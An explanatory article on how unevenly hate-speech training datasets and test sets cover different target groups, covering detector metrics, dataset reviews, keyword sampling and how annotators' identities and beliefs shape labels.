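# Uneven coverage of target groups in hate-speech training data and functional tests

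## Hate-speech detectors, target groups and the two kinds of error

A hate-speech detector is a program that reads a text and labels it hateful or not hateful. Social media companies use detectors to find posts that break their rules, and chatbot developers use them to check what people type and what the chatbot writes back. Most detectors learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. Hateful texts attack target groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people, and the examples concern some of these groups far more often than others. Detectors also recognise hate against some groups far better than against others, but showing that the uneven examples cause this difference requires separate evidence.

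### How a detector learns and where it works

Hate-speech detectors learn from texts, usually social media posts, that people have labelled. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built two detectors in the usual way, starting from BERT, a language model that had already learned the general patterns of English. They trained one copy further on 24,783 labelled tweets and another on 99,996. Only 5.8% of the tweets in the smaller set and 5.0% in the larger one were labelled "hateful". During training, the program computes a score for each tweet, compares it with the label and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. The researchers gave extra weight to errors on hateful tweets, because otherwise the program could do well by labelling nearly everything harmless. They kept a tenth of the tweets out of training and tested the finished detectors on those.

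Training of this sort reduces the error summed over all examples. Thirty tweets about a group, out of 25,000, add almost nothing to that sum, so a detector can finish training with a low error and still classify tweets about that group badly. This is the simplest reason to expect harm from thin coverage, meaning a dataset with few examples, hateful or harmless, about a group. The argument isn't conclusive, because BERT had already processed the word "disabled" many times in pretraining, and what it learns from insults to one group may carry over to another.

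Newer detectors depend less directly on labelled posts. In Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026), Ben Good, Meta's director of content policy, says that machine learning about two years earlier needed "a ton of data" on content that did and did not break the rules, whereas language models can work from context. This is Meta's description of its own system, not a measurement. Guard models, which are language models trained to label another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, still learn from labelled examples. Labelling also continues on YouTube, where, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, automated systems flag content, human reviewers check it, and their decisions train the systems further. Hate that the systems miss does not reach reviewers this way, so a gap in detection could persist for a long time unless users report the missed content.

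Many websites use a commercial detector instead of building their own. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services in *Lost in Moderation*. One, Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users included the New York Times. Another, OpenAI's moderation service, filtered hate speech for ChatGPT. The services return scores, and the customer decides whether to delete a post, put it behind an age barrier, hold it temporarily, or send it to a human moderator when its score is near the cut-off. Jigsaw advises against full automation. Developers of language models can also run a detector over web text before training and discard whatever it flags, so a mistaken flag removes a passage the new model could have learned from.

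### What counts as hate speech, and against whom

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The reason for abusing a member therefore matters. In an example from *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022), "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech, even if the person addressed happens to belong to a targeted group. It becomes hate speech if a slur for that group is added at the end, because the slur ties the threat to membership. The definition excludes ordinary rudeness, which researchers class under the broader term toxicity, and abuse of unprotected groups such as artists or capitalists. Companies may classify cases differently. YouTube, for example, handles insults to an identifiable individual under a separate harassment policy, even when they concern a protected attribute.

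Which groups qualify depends on the protected characteristics, the attributes that a definition names as grounds for protection. Race, religion, disability and sexual orientation appear on nearly every list. Beyond those, Meta's *Hateful conduct* and YouTube's *Hate speech policy* differ from each other and from the list that Röttger and colleagues drew from British, American and European law.

| Characteristic | Meta | YouTube | Röttger and colleagues |
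|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Only together with another characteristic | Yes | Yes |
| Caste | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender identity | Yes | Not by name; "Gender" is on the list | Yes |
| Immigration status | Against the most severe attacks only | Yes | No, though national origin is |
| Serious disease | Yes | No | No |
| Veteran status | No | Yes | No |
| Victims of major violent events | No | Yes | No |
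| Pregnancy and familial status | No | No | Yes |

An attack on people for being veterans therefore breaks YouTube's rule but not Meta's. A detector trained on posts labelled under one list of protected groups will make "errors" under the other, even if it learned its training labels well. National laws differ too. Khurana and colleagues point out that Belgian criminal law, unlike Dutch law, counts language as a basis for a protected group. Some datasets don't specify who can be a target. According to Khurana and colleagues, one of these is the smaller of the two tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues used. People also disagree about whether a dominant group can be a target.

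Platforms' lists of protected characteristics also change over time. The Future of Free Speech (2023) traced the policies of eight large platforms back to their founding and found a substantial increase in the characteristics they protect. YouTube, by contrast, dropped the words "gender identity and expression" from its policy, as Tubefilter reports in *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025). Karg, in *Would it stay up?*, counts 29 versions of the rules of nine platforms since 2022, and one of the nine platforms, Truth Social, has no hate rule. Labels from a few years ago can therefore reflect a definition that nobody now enforces.

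### Explicit hate, implicit hate and coded phrasing

Explicit hate states its hostility openly, through slurs, threats or direct insults, as in Röttger and colleagues' test sentence "[Group] are disgusting". Implicit hate conveys hostility without slurs or profanity, for instance by stereotype, sarcasm or metaphor. Their sentence "[Group] belong in a zoo" contains no word that is offensive by itself.

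Some posts lack even an identity term, a word such as "Muslims" or "women" that names a group without judging it. Khurana and colleagues cite a post about a train accident whose author asked whether the drivers had one of three stereotypical foreign names and added a hashtag about refugees. Hartmann and colleagues sometimes use "implicit" only for messages like this one, with no identity term, whereas Röttger and colleagues apply it to the zoo sentence, which names its target. The difference matters when comparing results, because a detector that reacts to group names could flag the zoo sentence but would find no such name in the train post.

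Coded phrasing is implicit hate that relies on a word or phrase whose hateful meaning only some readers know. Meta's policy covers it by treating certain words, "based on local nuance", as proxies for a protected characteristic. For example, since July 2024 Meta has removed attacks on "Zionists" that use old antisemitic tropes about Jewish control or conspiracy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes hate speech glorification*. "Zionist" also has an ordinary political meaning, so neither a moderator nor a program can tell from the word alone whether a post is hateful.

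### Scores, and what an overall score leaves out

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. Of the hateful posts, 900 target group A and 100 target group B. The detector catches 810 of the posts against A, a recall of 90%, and 40 of the posts against B, a recall of 40%. It also flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless posts. The usual measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Definition | In the invented example |
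|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels ÷ all posts | (850 + 8,550) ÷ 10,000 = 94% |
| Precision | Hateful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged | 850 ÷ 1,300 = 65% |
| Recall | Hateful posts flagged ÷ all hateful posts | 850 ÷ 1,000 = 85% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 74% |
| AUC | Chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one | Needs the scores themselves |
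| Group gap | Score for the best-served group − score for the worst-served group | 90 − 40 = 50 points of recall |

Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when hate is rare. In the smaller tweet collection, a program that labeled every tweet harmless would be right 94.2% of the time. Researchers therefore often report F1, or macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless labels. The two BERT detectors had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. If a test contains only hateful sentences, accuracy and recall are equal.

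AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when a detector scores every hateful text above every harmless one. Unlike the other measures, it does not depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text hateful, so AUC and accuracy can differ widely. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups in which the hate is mostly implicit. It reached an AUC of 0.829 but an accuracy of only 61.6%, flagging 1.2% of the harmless statements and missing 75.4% of the hateful ones. Perspective ranked the statements fairly well, and much of the failure came from a threshold too high for that kind of text.

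In the invented example, the overall recall of 85% is a weighted average, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, so group B has little effect on it. If the detector missed every post against B, overall recall would still be 81%. Raising recall for A by 6 points would add 5.4 points to the total, while raising recall for B by 50 points would add 5. A developer who tracks only the total therefore has little incentive to improve recall for B, and can neglect the group without intending to.

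Small groups are also harder to measure. With 100 posts against B, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. With ten posts, the margin grows to about 30. Hartmann and colleagues had this problem when they swapped one identity term for another in otherwise identical sentences. They could not draw a robust conclusion about disabled people because one of their two sources contained no sentences about them and the other contained very few. If a test set has too few examples for a group, it can fail to reveal a gap between groups, regardless of the training data.

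### Under-detection and over-flagging

A hate-speech detector can miss hateful text (a false negative, or under-detection) or flag harmless text (a false positive, or over-flagging). The false-negative rate is the share of hateful texts that the detector misses, which equals 100% minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Under-detection leaves the target group exposed to hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues link it to a loss of trust and to people leaving a platform. Over-flagging mostly affects speech by or about the group: neutral remarks that contain an identity term, slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and counter-speech, which often has to quote the hate it answers. One worker at an organisation that deals with online hate told Röttger and colleagues that people quote abusers to call them out, "but that will get picked up by the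 system". Hartmann and colleagues also cite research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led disabled users to censor themselves.

For a given set of scores, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Policy changes often do the same. When Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent posts. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reports that Facebook's removals of hate speech fell from about 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. That fall does not measure how much hate the company now misses or how many wrongful removals it now avoids, because the rules, the detection methods and perhaps the posts themselves all changed over the same months.

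Despite the trade-off between the two kinds of error, the same detector often makes both against the same group. All five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ+ people, and also over-flagged harmless content related to them. Good suggested to the Australian royal commission that Meta's earlier system, which was meant to suppress antisemitism, had restricted some Jewish communities from speaking out against it.

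A detector that relies on identity terms would behave this way. In HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms they searched for were labelled "hate speech". A program trained on such data can lower its error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of hate speech. If it then gives a harmless sentence with that word a score of 0.7 and a hateful insinuation without it a score of 0.2, no threshold classifies both correctly. Adding more hateful examples about the group without harmless ones may even make the over-flagging worse.

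### Three questions for the evidence

Three questions need separate answers: what hateful and harmless text the data contain about each group, which groups detectors fail and with which kind of error, and whether the content of the data causes those failures.

Counting examples can answer the first question and testing detectors can answer the second, but a match between the two results would not settle the third. Hate against one group may take subtler forms, or annotators may label it less reliably. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge their comparison of groups assumes that the labels are right and that no group has more borderline cases than another. Röttger and colleagues write that a poor result on their test can stem from gaps in the training data or from a limit in the model's design. Their two BERT detectors had the same design but were trained on different tweets and did poorly on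 different groups, which suggests that the training data caused the difference. Yet the two datasets differed in size, sampling and labelling as well as in the groups they covered. To isolate the effect of coverage, a researcher has to change only the training examples about one group, retrain the detector and test it again.

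## Which groups the training datasets contain

*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) counts the target groups named in a decade of papers introducing new datasets. It covers 492 datasets, far more than earlier counts such as *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (2020), which covered 63 public datasets. Its figures are good evidence of which groups researchers set out to study, but weaker evidence of which groups the texts attack.

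### The targets that researchers name

In early 2022 Yu and colleagues searched three databases of research papers, combining words such as "hate", "troll" and "dehumanize" with words for datasets and online sources. The search returned 2,533 papers, the latest from March 2022. Three researchers screened the titles, then the abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. They kept 341 papers that introduced new text data from online sources and mentioned a computational method. These papers introduced 492 datasets in total, as 80 of them introduced more than one. For each dataset the researchers recorded any target group its creators had mentioned in their definition of hate or their procedure for collecting and labelling text.

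| Target named by the dataset's creators | Datasets | Share of all 492 | Share of the 314 with any named target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 188 | 38% | 60% |
| Gender | 172 | 35% | 55% |
| Religion | 158 | 32% | 50% |
| Sexuality | 110 | 22% | 35% |
| Political affiliation | 92 | 19% | 29% |
| No target | 178 | 36% | – |

A dataset can have several targets, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Another 103 datasets had targets outside the review's categories, such as celebrities or students. Age, body image, social class and disability were rare targets. The range of targets has widened since 2017, and datasets with several targets have become more common.

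Neglect doesn't explain all of the 36% of datasets without a named target. Yu and colleagues included work on cyberbullying, offensive language and toxicity, and only 28% of their datasets have hate speech as their stated subject. A researcher who collects insults between classmates has little reason to list protected groups. The figures also don't reflect dataset size, since each dataset counts once whether it holds 500 tweets or a million comments, and a single mention in a definition is enough for a group to count. Developers can't train on everything in the table either. The creators of 251 datasets said that they were publicly available, and Yu and colleagues found working access to 230.

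Race is the most frequent target in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish, French and mixed Hindi-English ones, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect local politics and culture, and warn that they have consequences for multilingual detectors. For example, a developer who merges a Spanish dataset about women with an Arabic one about religion gets few Arabic examples of hate against women, although the merged dataset appears to cover both topics in both languages.

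### From the definition to the text

A finished dataset may lack groups that its definition of hate mentions and contain groups that nobody planned for. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of target. A conceptualised target is a group that the definition mentions. An operationalised target is one that the creators take concrete steps to cover, such as searching for related keywords or giving annotators a label for it. A detected target is one that appears in the texts, whether or not the definition mentions it. Researchers might define hate as attacks based on age, gender or religion, but give annotators labels only for gender, and end up with a collection that also contains attacks on left-wing voters.

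For the full set of 492 datasets, Yu and colleagues merged the groups in each dataset's definition (conceptualised targets) with the groups its creators took concrete steps to track (operationalised targets), because their own annotators often disagreed about which passage of a paper counted as its definition. They separated the two for 15 widely cited datasets, which they describe as English-language and chose because they were easy to obtain. In only three of the 15 did the creators track exactly the groups in their definition. In seven, the creators did not track some of the groups they had defined. Annotators for these seven often saw a list of groups in the instructions but marked each text only as hateful or not, which costs less than labelling targets and suits detectors that give a yes-or-no answer. In two datasets, the creators tracked more groups than they had defined. Bretschneider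 and Peters, for example, set out to study hostility to immigrants but added politicians as a target after finding several discussions about them in their data. The remaining three datasets had no targets at either stage.

In the seven datasets without target labels, a developer who wants to fill gaps can't count the examples about each group to see which groups have too few.

Yu and colleagues identified the detected targets by searching the same 15 datasets for words from a dictionary with eleven categories of target. In datasets with declared targets, a single undeclared category accounted for between 1% and 16% of hateful texts. The only value of 16% in the detailed results is for political affiliation, in a dataset by Gao and Huang. The total for all undeclared categories in that dataset could be higher. The 16% is a share of all its hateful texts, including the 46% in which the dictionary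 found no target. Without those texts, the share would be about 30%. Yu and colleagues worry that a detector trained on such data could learn to flag political opinions while its developers believe that it detects misogyny.

They also noticed that groups were better represented when the creators had taken concrete steps to include them. Groups that appeared only in the definition were often scarce or missing in the texts. With 15 datasets this is only suggestive, but a plausible explanation is that having a label or keyword for a group makes researchers look for it, while just naming it in a definition doesn't.

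### Checking the word list

These results depend on the dictionary, because a text counts towards a category if it contains one of that category's terms. The dictionary's core is a list of 51 terms that earlier researchers had selected from more than 750 on Hatebase, a website where users submit hateful vocabulary. Yu and colleagues added terms from other studies.

Yu and colleagues checked the method by reading 33 matched texts, three for each category, and found the correct target in 21, or 64%. However, they report a macro-average precision of 68%. A macro-average is the average of the categories' separate precision scores, so with three texts in every category it must equal the overall 64%. The categories may have had unequal numbers in practice, perhaps because some texts matched several of them, but the description of the sample doesn't mention this. The small sample is a bigger weakness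 than this discrepancy. With 33 texts the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and three texts are too few to judge precision in any single category. They acknowledge that agreement was low for age and body image.

They did not measure the dictionary's recall, but it can be roughly estimated from their results. Jha and Mamidi built their dataset to study sexism on Twitter, so nearly all of its hateful tweets should concern gender. The dictionary matched a gender term in 60% of them and no target in 36%. In Bretschneider and Peters's collection of statements against foreigners, it matched no target in 85% of hateful texts and a nationality term in 1%. If recall varies this much, a difference between two groups' shares may come from the word lists rather than the data.

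Researchers rarely name disability as a target, yet 9% of hateful texts across the 15 datasets matched the disability list. The same share matched the race list, and only 4% matched the religion list. In two of the datasets, the disability share was 24% and 27%.

The list in the appendix probably explains this. The entries for disability are all insults, with no neutral terms such as "disabled", "deaf" or "autistic", whereas the religion list includes "Muslim" and the gender list includes "women". Most of the insults are variants of a few slurs that people also use for anyone they consider stupid or clumsy. One blends such a slur with "liberal" and also appears on the political list. The dictionary would therefore count a tweet that directs one of these slurs at a referee but miss a sentence that calls disabled people a burden on the taxpayer.

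Another dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the general use may be common. Its annotators highlighted the words that made a post hateful or offensive. One of the three words they highlighted most in offensive posts was a slur from the disability list, and the three together occurred in 47% of all offensive posts. Yet disability was not among the target groups that annotators could choose. Most of the dictionary's disability matches are therefore probably general insults, although Yu and colleagues did not sort the matches by use, so their figures cannot confirm this. Such insults arguably demean disabled people whoever receives them, but as training examples they mostly teach a detector to react to the slurs themselves, so the 9% is poor evidence that the datasets cover hate against disabled people.

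### Skew inside single datasets

A dataset can include a group and still have very few examples about it. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the target labels in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. They found that the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances, while the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%. The largest group has 894 times as many instances as the smallest, so the smallest can appear in at most about 22 posts. Mathew and colleagues report that Africans, Muslims and Jews were the most frequent targets of hateful posts, and that women, Africans and gay people were the most frequent targets of posts that were offensive but not hateful.

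The ratio of 894:1 compares only the groups with the most and fewest instances. On average, a group in the top three has about 55 times as many instances as one in the bottom ten. The ratio also depends on how many rare groups the list includes. Zhang and colleagues count 23 groups. For the same posts, Mathew and colleagues list 16, after removing several categories of sexual and gender orientation because few posts concerned them. They analyse only the ten groups with at least 100 posts each, and among those ten the ratio cannot exceed about 200:1.

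For Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of English comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, Zhang and colleagues give a ratio of 12:1 across 39 groups. They base it on 39,565 comments, but *Rating the Raters* (2026) puts the corpus at 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people, so the ratio may describe only part of it. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports a familiar order, with comments about race and gender the most common and comments about age, disability and religion less so. The 12:1 ratio is far more balanced than HateXplain's, which suggests that text written by people need not be extremely skewed, even with a longer list of groups.

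### Counts since 2022 and outside English

No count of named targets on the same scale seems to exist for datasets published after March 2022. Later surveys have concentrated on how researchers build datasets, including whether they define hate speech. Without a definition, readers can't tell which groups the labels were meant to protect. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 datasets in 36 languages and found no definition for 23 of them. *HatePRISM* (2025) reports a clear definition in only 66% of 38 dataset papers.

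The two larger reviews also disagree about whether the share of English datasets has changed. Yu and colleagues found English in 61% of their datasets but saw a shift towards other languages after 2017, while Wang and colleagues found that the English share had stayed stable. This stable share also contradicts a third review, by Tonneau and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that different search scopes and methods may explain that contradiction, and they may also explain the disagreement with Yu and colleagues.

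Some newer collections include counts of the groups targeted. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label the target of each hateful tweet. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) gives the targets of 6,036 offensive tweets. The slightly older *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, uses nine categories of hate.

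| Collection | Largest category | Gender | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhammad and colleagues | Politics: 7,419 | 384 | 182 |
| *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* | Politics, sports and similar: 1,992 | 21 | 17, including appearance and wealth |
| *HateBR* | Political parties: 496 | 97 | No category |

Politics is the most common target in all three, although many definitions of hate speech, including Meta's and YouTube's, do not protect political affiliation. Gender, the second most common target in the review by Yu and colleagues, is rare in the Arabic and African data. Creators of Arabic datasets name religion as a target most often, but it accounts for only 13.5% of the target labels in the Arabic corpus, about half the share of origin and ethnicity, so counting datasets and counting texts can give different rankings.

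In the African data, ethnicity is the largest category in seven languages, politics in five, religion in two and gender in one (isiXhosa). Eight of the 15 languages have no examples of hate against disabled people, and 112 of the 182 such examples are in Swahili. The totals are approximate because the published tables are not fully consistent. Muhammad and colleagues report 388 hateful tweets but 1,021 targets for Somali, and 343 hateful tweets but 72 targets for Hausa. Annotators could choose several targets for one tweet, which might explain the surplus in Somali but not the shortfall in Hausa.

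Intersectional targets, such as Black women or disabled migrants, are even harder to find in the counts. Yu and colleagues found few datasets that track them. This is partly because some labeling schemes can't record an attack on two identities at once. Wang and colleagues found 24 datasets that give each text exactly one of several labels. HateXplain allows several targets, and one of its example posts is labeled as targeting both women and Africans. Such a post adds one to each group's count, but the published totals don't show how many posts attack both. For one of its analyses, *Rating the Raters* keeps only comments for which at least 75% of annotators agreed on a single target identity, a filter that would tend to exclude attacks on two groups. Zhang and colleagues also leave intersectional identities out of their dataset.

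### How the skew arises

Most of the skew probably comes from how researchers choose which texts to collect. Hateful posts are a small share of the posts on a platform, so annotators who read a random sample spend most of their time on harmless text. Keyword search saves much of that time. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of 135 datasets used it. Yu and colleagues found an explicit collection procedure for only 170 of their 492 datasets, and a list of terms in 52 of those 170.

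A keyword search changes each group's share of the hateful posts collected. Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 hateful posts, and the search terms occur in 600 of the posts against group A but only 100 of those against group B. The search then returns six times as many examples about A. Group B is most underrepresented if people attack it through stereotypes and insinuation, for which no keyword exists.

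Researchers also reuse keyword lists from earlier projects. Mathew and colleagues combined the lists of three earlier studies to collect HateXplain. Muhammad and colleagues took some of their terms from Hatebase, as Yu and colleagues did for their dictionary. A group missing from an early list can thus stay missing for years. Muhammad and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking native speakers for terms and by having social media influencers ask their followers. They still found almost no hate against disabled people in most languages. This may be because little of it exists on Twitter in those languages or because the people who suggested keywords did not think of it, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

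Convenience also shapes the choice of platform. Twitter supplied 55% of the datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed, and 252 of the 341 papers drew on a single platform. Muhammad and colleagues attribute part of Twitter's appeal to its free academic access, since suspended, which let them collect up to 10 million tweets a month. A dataset drawn from one platform reflects whom that platform's users attack. In HateXplain, the social network Gab supplied 55% of all posts but 88% of the hateful ones, so the hateful examples mostly reflect the hostilities of Gab's users.

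Topics and events have a similar effect. In *HateBR*, 70% of the Instagram posts sampled for comments were about the government, which helps explain why attacks on parties outnumber sexist comments by five to one. Yu and colleagues took many of the age terms in their dictionary from a study of hate during the Covid-19 pandemic, including slogans that welcomed the deaths of old people. A search with those terms would find little of the hostility to old people expressed in other years.

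Researchers based in the United States contributed to 27% of the datasets in the review, and English is the most common dataset language even for researchers in countries where it has no official status. Yu and colleagues see a practical incentive to use English, since it has better tools and an English dataset attracts more users. Datasets in most other languages depend on researchers in the countries that speak them. Coverage of groups that people attack mainly in a language with few researchers therefore depends on a few teams.

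Researchers sometimes leave out a group because it is rare in the data. Mathew and colleagues analyzed only target communities with at least 100 posts, which excluded Buddhists, Hindus, Christians, Indigenous people, men and heterosexual people. The cutoff is statistically sensible, but a reader who sees only the ten remaining groups cannot tell how little data there was for the others.

### What "even" should mean

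The literature has no agreed standard for what makes a dataset even. The simplest is an equal number of examples for each group. Zhang and colleagues used this standard for their machine-written training set, taking up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless examples for each of 34 groups. This prevents a small group from disappearing in the average, and the harmless examples guard against over-flagging. But the balance depends on how researchers divide people into groups. If they split "Asian" into five nationalities, Asian people receive five times as many examples. The 34 groups also include men, Christians and straight people, so equal numbers give hate against straight people as much weight as hate against gay people.

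A dataset could instead contain each group in proportion to the hate it receives. A detector trained this way should make the fewest errors overall on the platform where those proportions hold. Keyword searches distort the proportions, so the data would have to come from random samples of a live platform, and the result would apply only to that platform and period. Proportional data can also contain very few examples for a small group. In the smaller of the two tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues used, about 1,440 tweets were hateful, so a group that received 1% of the hate would have about 14 examples.

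A third option is to allocate examples by severity of harm. Khurana and colleagues argue that hateful sentences can do far more damage to groups without power than to a dominant group. They describe three ways to treat a dominant group: leave it out, include it on equal terms, or include it only for the worst attacks, such as calls for violence. They add that the speaker's position can matter too, since a chief executive who disparages women engineers may do more harm than an ordinary user. Dutch law, however, does not always distinguish dominant groups from others. Researchers would also need a way to measure harm. Annotators of Measuring Hate Speech rated each comment on items that range from respect and insult to dehumanisation, violence and genocide, but these ratings measure the severity of the wording, not its effect on the people it attacks.

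Yu and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine an ideal ratio. They ask only that a dataset represent the groups it claims to cover, and many of the 15 datasets do not. The choice is easier for test sets, because a test that compares groups should have a similar and sufficient number of examples for each, however common the hate is. For training, the useful number depends on how much of what a detector learns about one group applies to others. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) examines this by training detectors on hate against one group and testing them on others. A group may need few examples of its own if much carries over, but it may need many more than an equal share if people attack it with stereotypes and vocabulary specific to it.

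## How people label hate against different groups

Every recall or accuracy figure compares a detector's output with labels that people assigned. If people judge hate against one group more leniently than hate against another, a detector can learn that difference from its training examples, and its output will be scored as correct on a test with similar labels. Published datasets rarely include the information needed to check for this. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 give no demographic information about the annotators, and only six report annotators' sexual orientation. In 48 datasets, the final label is the one most annotators chose, and nine datasets exclude texts on which annotators disagreed.

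### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard set measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The higher people scored on these racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.574). The beliefs account for about a third of the variation in average ratings. Race made less difference, with Black participants giving the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

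In a second study, closer to the way researchers usually build datasets, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two Black people, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings. The effect looks weaker, but the researchers measured each attitude with one question instead of a set, which makes the measurement noisier. Both studies cover only hate against Black people, so they don't show whether prejudice against Muslims or disabled people affects labels as strongly.

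A small group has little influence over the labels even when the pool of annotators is mixed. In the first study, 13% of participants were Black. If a dataset's creators drew three annotators at random from such a pool for each post, Black annotators would be the majority for fewer than 5% of posts. A pool that matches the population by race can also still lean towards particular beliefs, which mattered more than race in these studies.

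### Lenient annotators and mild comments

A low rating can mean that the comment is mild or that the annotator is lenient. The Measuring Hate Speech project, whose comments the previous section counted by target, tried to separate the two. As *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes, each annotator rated 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set. The shared comments make it possible to compare annotators who otherwise read different texts. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment. The researchers then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing:

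log (p_k ÷ p_{k−1}) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − threshold of the annotator − difficulty of step k

Here p_k is the probability that the annotator chooses answer k, and p_{k−1} is the probability of the next milder answer. An annotator with a high threshold chooses the harsher answer only for more hateful comments.

*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used this model to compare how annotators of different races labeled comments of equal estimated hatefulness. Annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group. The researchers call this "sensitivity" and avoid the word "bias", which would imply that the annotators were departing from a correct label.

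A broader analysis of the same project's data gives a less uniform result. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) used 135,556 labels from 8,472 annotators to compare annotators who had a given attribute with those who did not, on posts about a given target. They measured prevalence, the share of comparisons in which the two sides chose different labels, and intensity, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows how one-sided those differences were. On posts against a sexual minority, for example, transgender women differed from other annotators 16% of the time, with an intensity of 0.92, which means they chose the more hateful label in about 96% of the disputed cases.

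Of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target, 900 showed a significant difference in ratings. For 16 of 29 attributes, people rated hate against their own group significantly differently from outsiders. Members gave higher ratings for ten of these attributes and lower ratings for six, so many groups, but far from all, are more sensitive to hate against themselves.

Giorgi and colleagues also conclude that annotators as a whole tend to overestimate hate based on disability and sexual orientation and to underestimate hate against migrant workers and transgender people. The evidence for this is weaker because each of their figures compares some annotators with the rest, not with an outside standard. The Rasch model also lacks an outside standard, so if every annotator judged insults to transgender people leniently, it would give those comments low hatefulness scores.

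### Members of the target group and outsiders

For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues took 2,520 of ToxiGen's machine-written statements and added versions with an invented conversation around them, for a total of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the target group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group. The members' verdict differed from the outsiders' on 27.5% of posts.

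Some of that disagreement is noise, since two panels of three members would also sometimes disagree. But noise alone should make outsiders too harsh about as often as too lenient, and for several groups the errors were mostly in one direction. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

| Target group | Outsiders, judged by members' ratings | Alpha |
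|---|---|---|
| Women | More often see harm where members see none | 0.47 |
| Jewish people | More often see harm where members see none | 0.41 |
| Mexican people | Roughly balanced | 0.40 |
| Latino people | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Muslims | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Black people | More often see harm where members see none | 0.32 |
| Asian people | More often miss harm that members see | 0.32 |
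| LGBTQ+ people | More often see harm where members see none | 0.30 |

A detector trained on labels from people outside the targeted groups would therefore tend to flag too many posts about women and miss hate against Asian people, even if the training data had equal numbers of examples about both groups, so counting examples would not reveal the cause.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) made a similar comparison for ableism in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*. They collected 175 ableist comments and 25 harmless ones, and had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI systems rate them. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07 out of 10, while three commercial toxicity classifiers averaged 2.46. Nearly two thirds of the ableist comments were implicit, such as praising someone as brave for living with a disability.

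The gap between 7.07 and 2.46 probably overstates the disagreement. The researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, so the collection favours comments that disabled people had already objected to. Participants also read definitions of toxicity and ableism before rating. Classifier scores also differ from severity ratings. Perspective, one of the three classifiers, estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. Even so, a site using an ordinary threshold would leave up a low-scoring comment that disabled people rate at 7.

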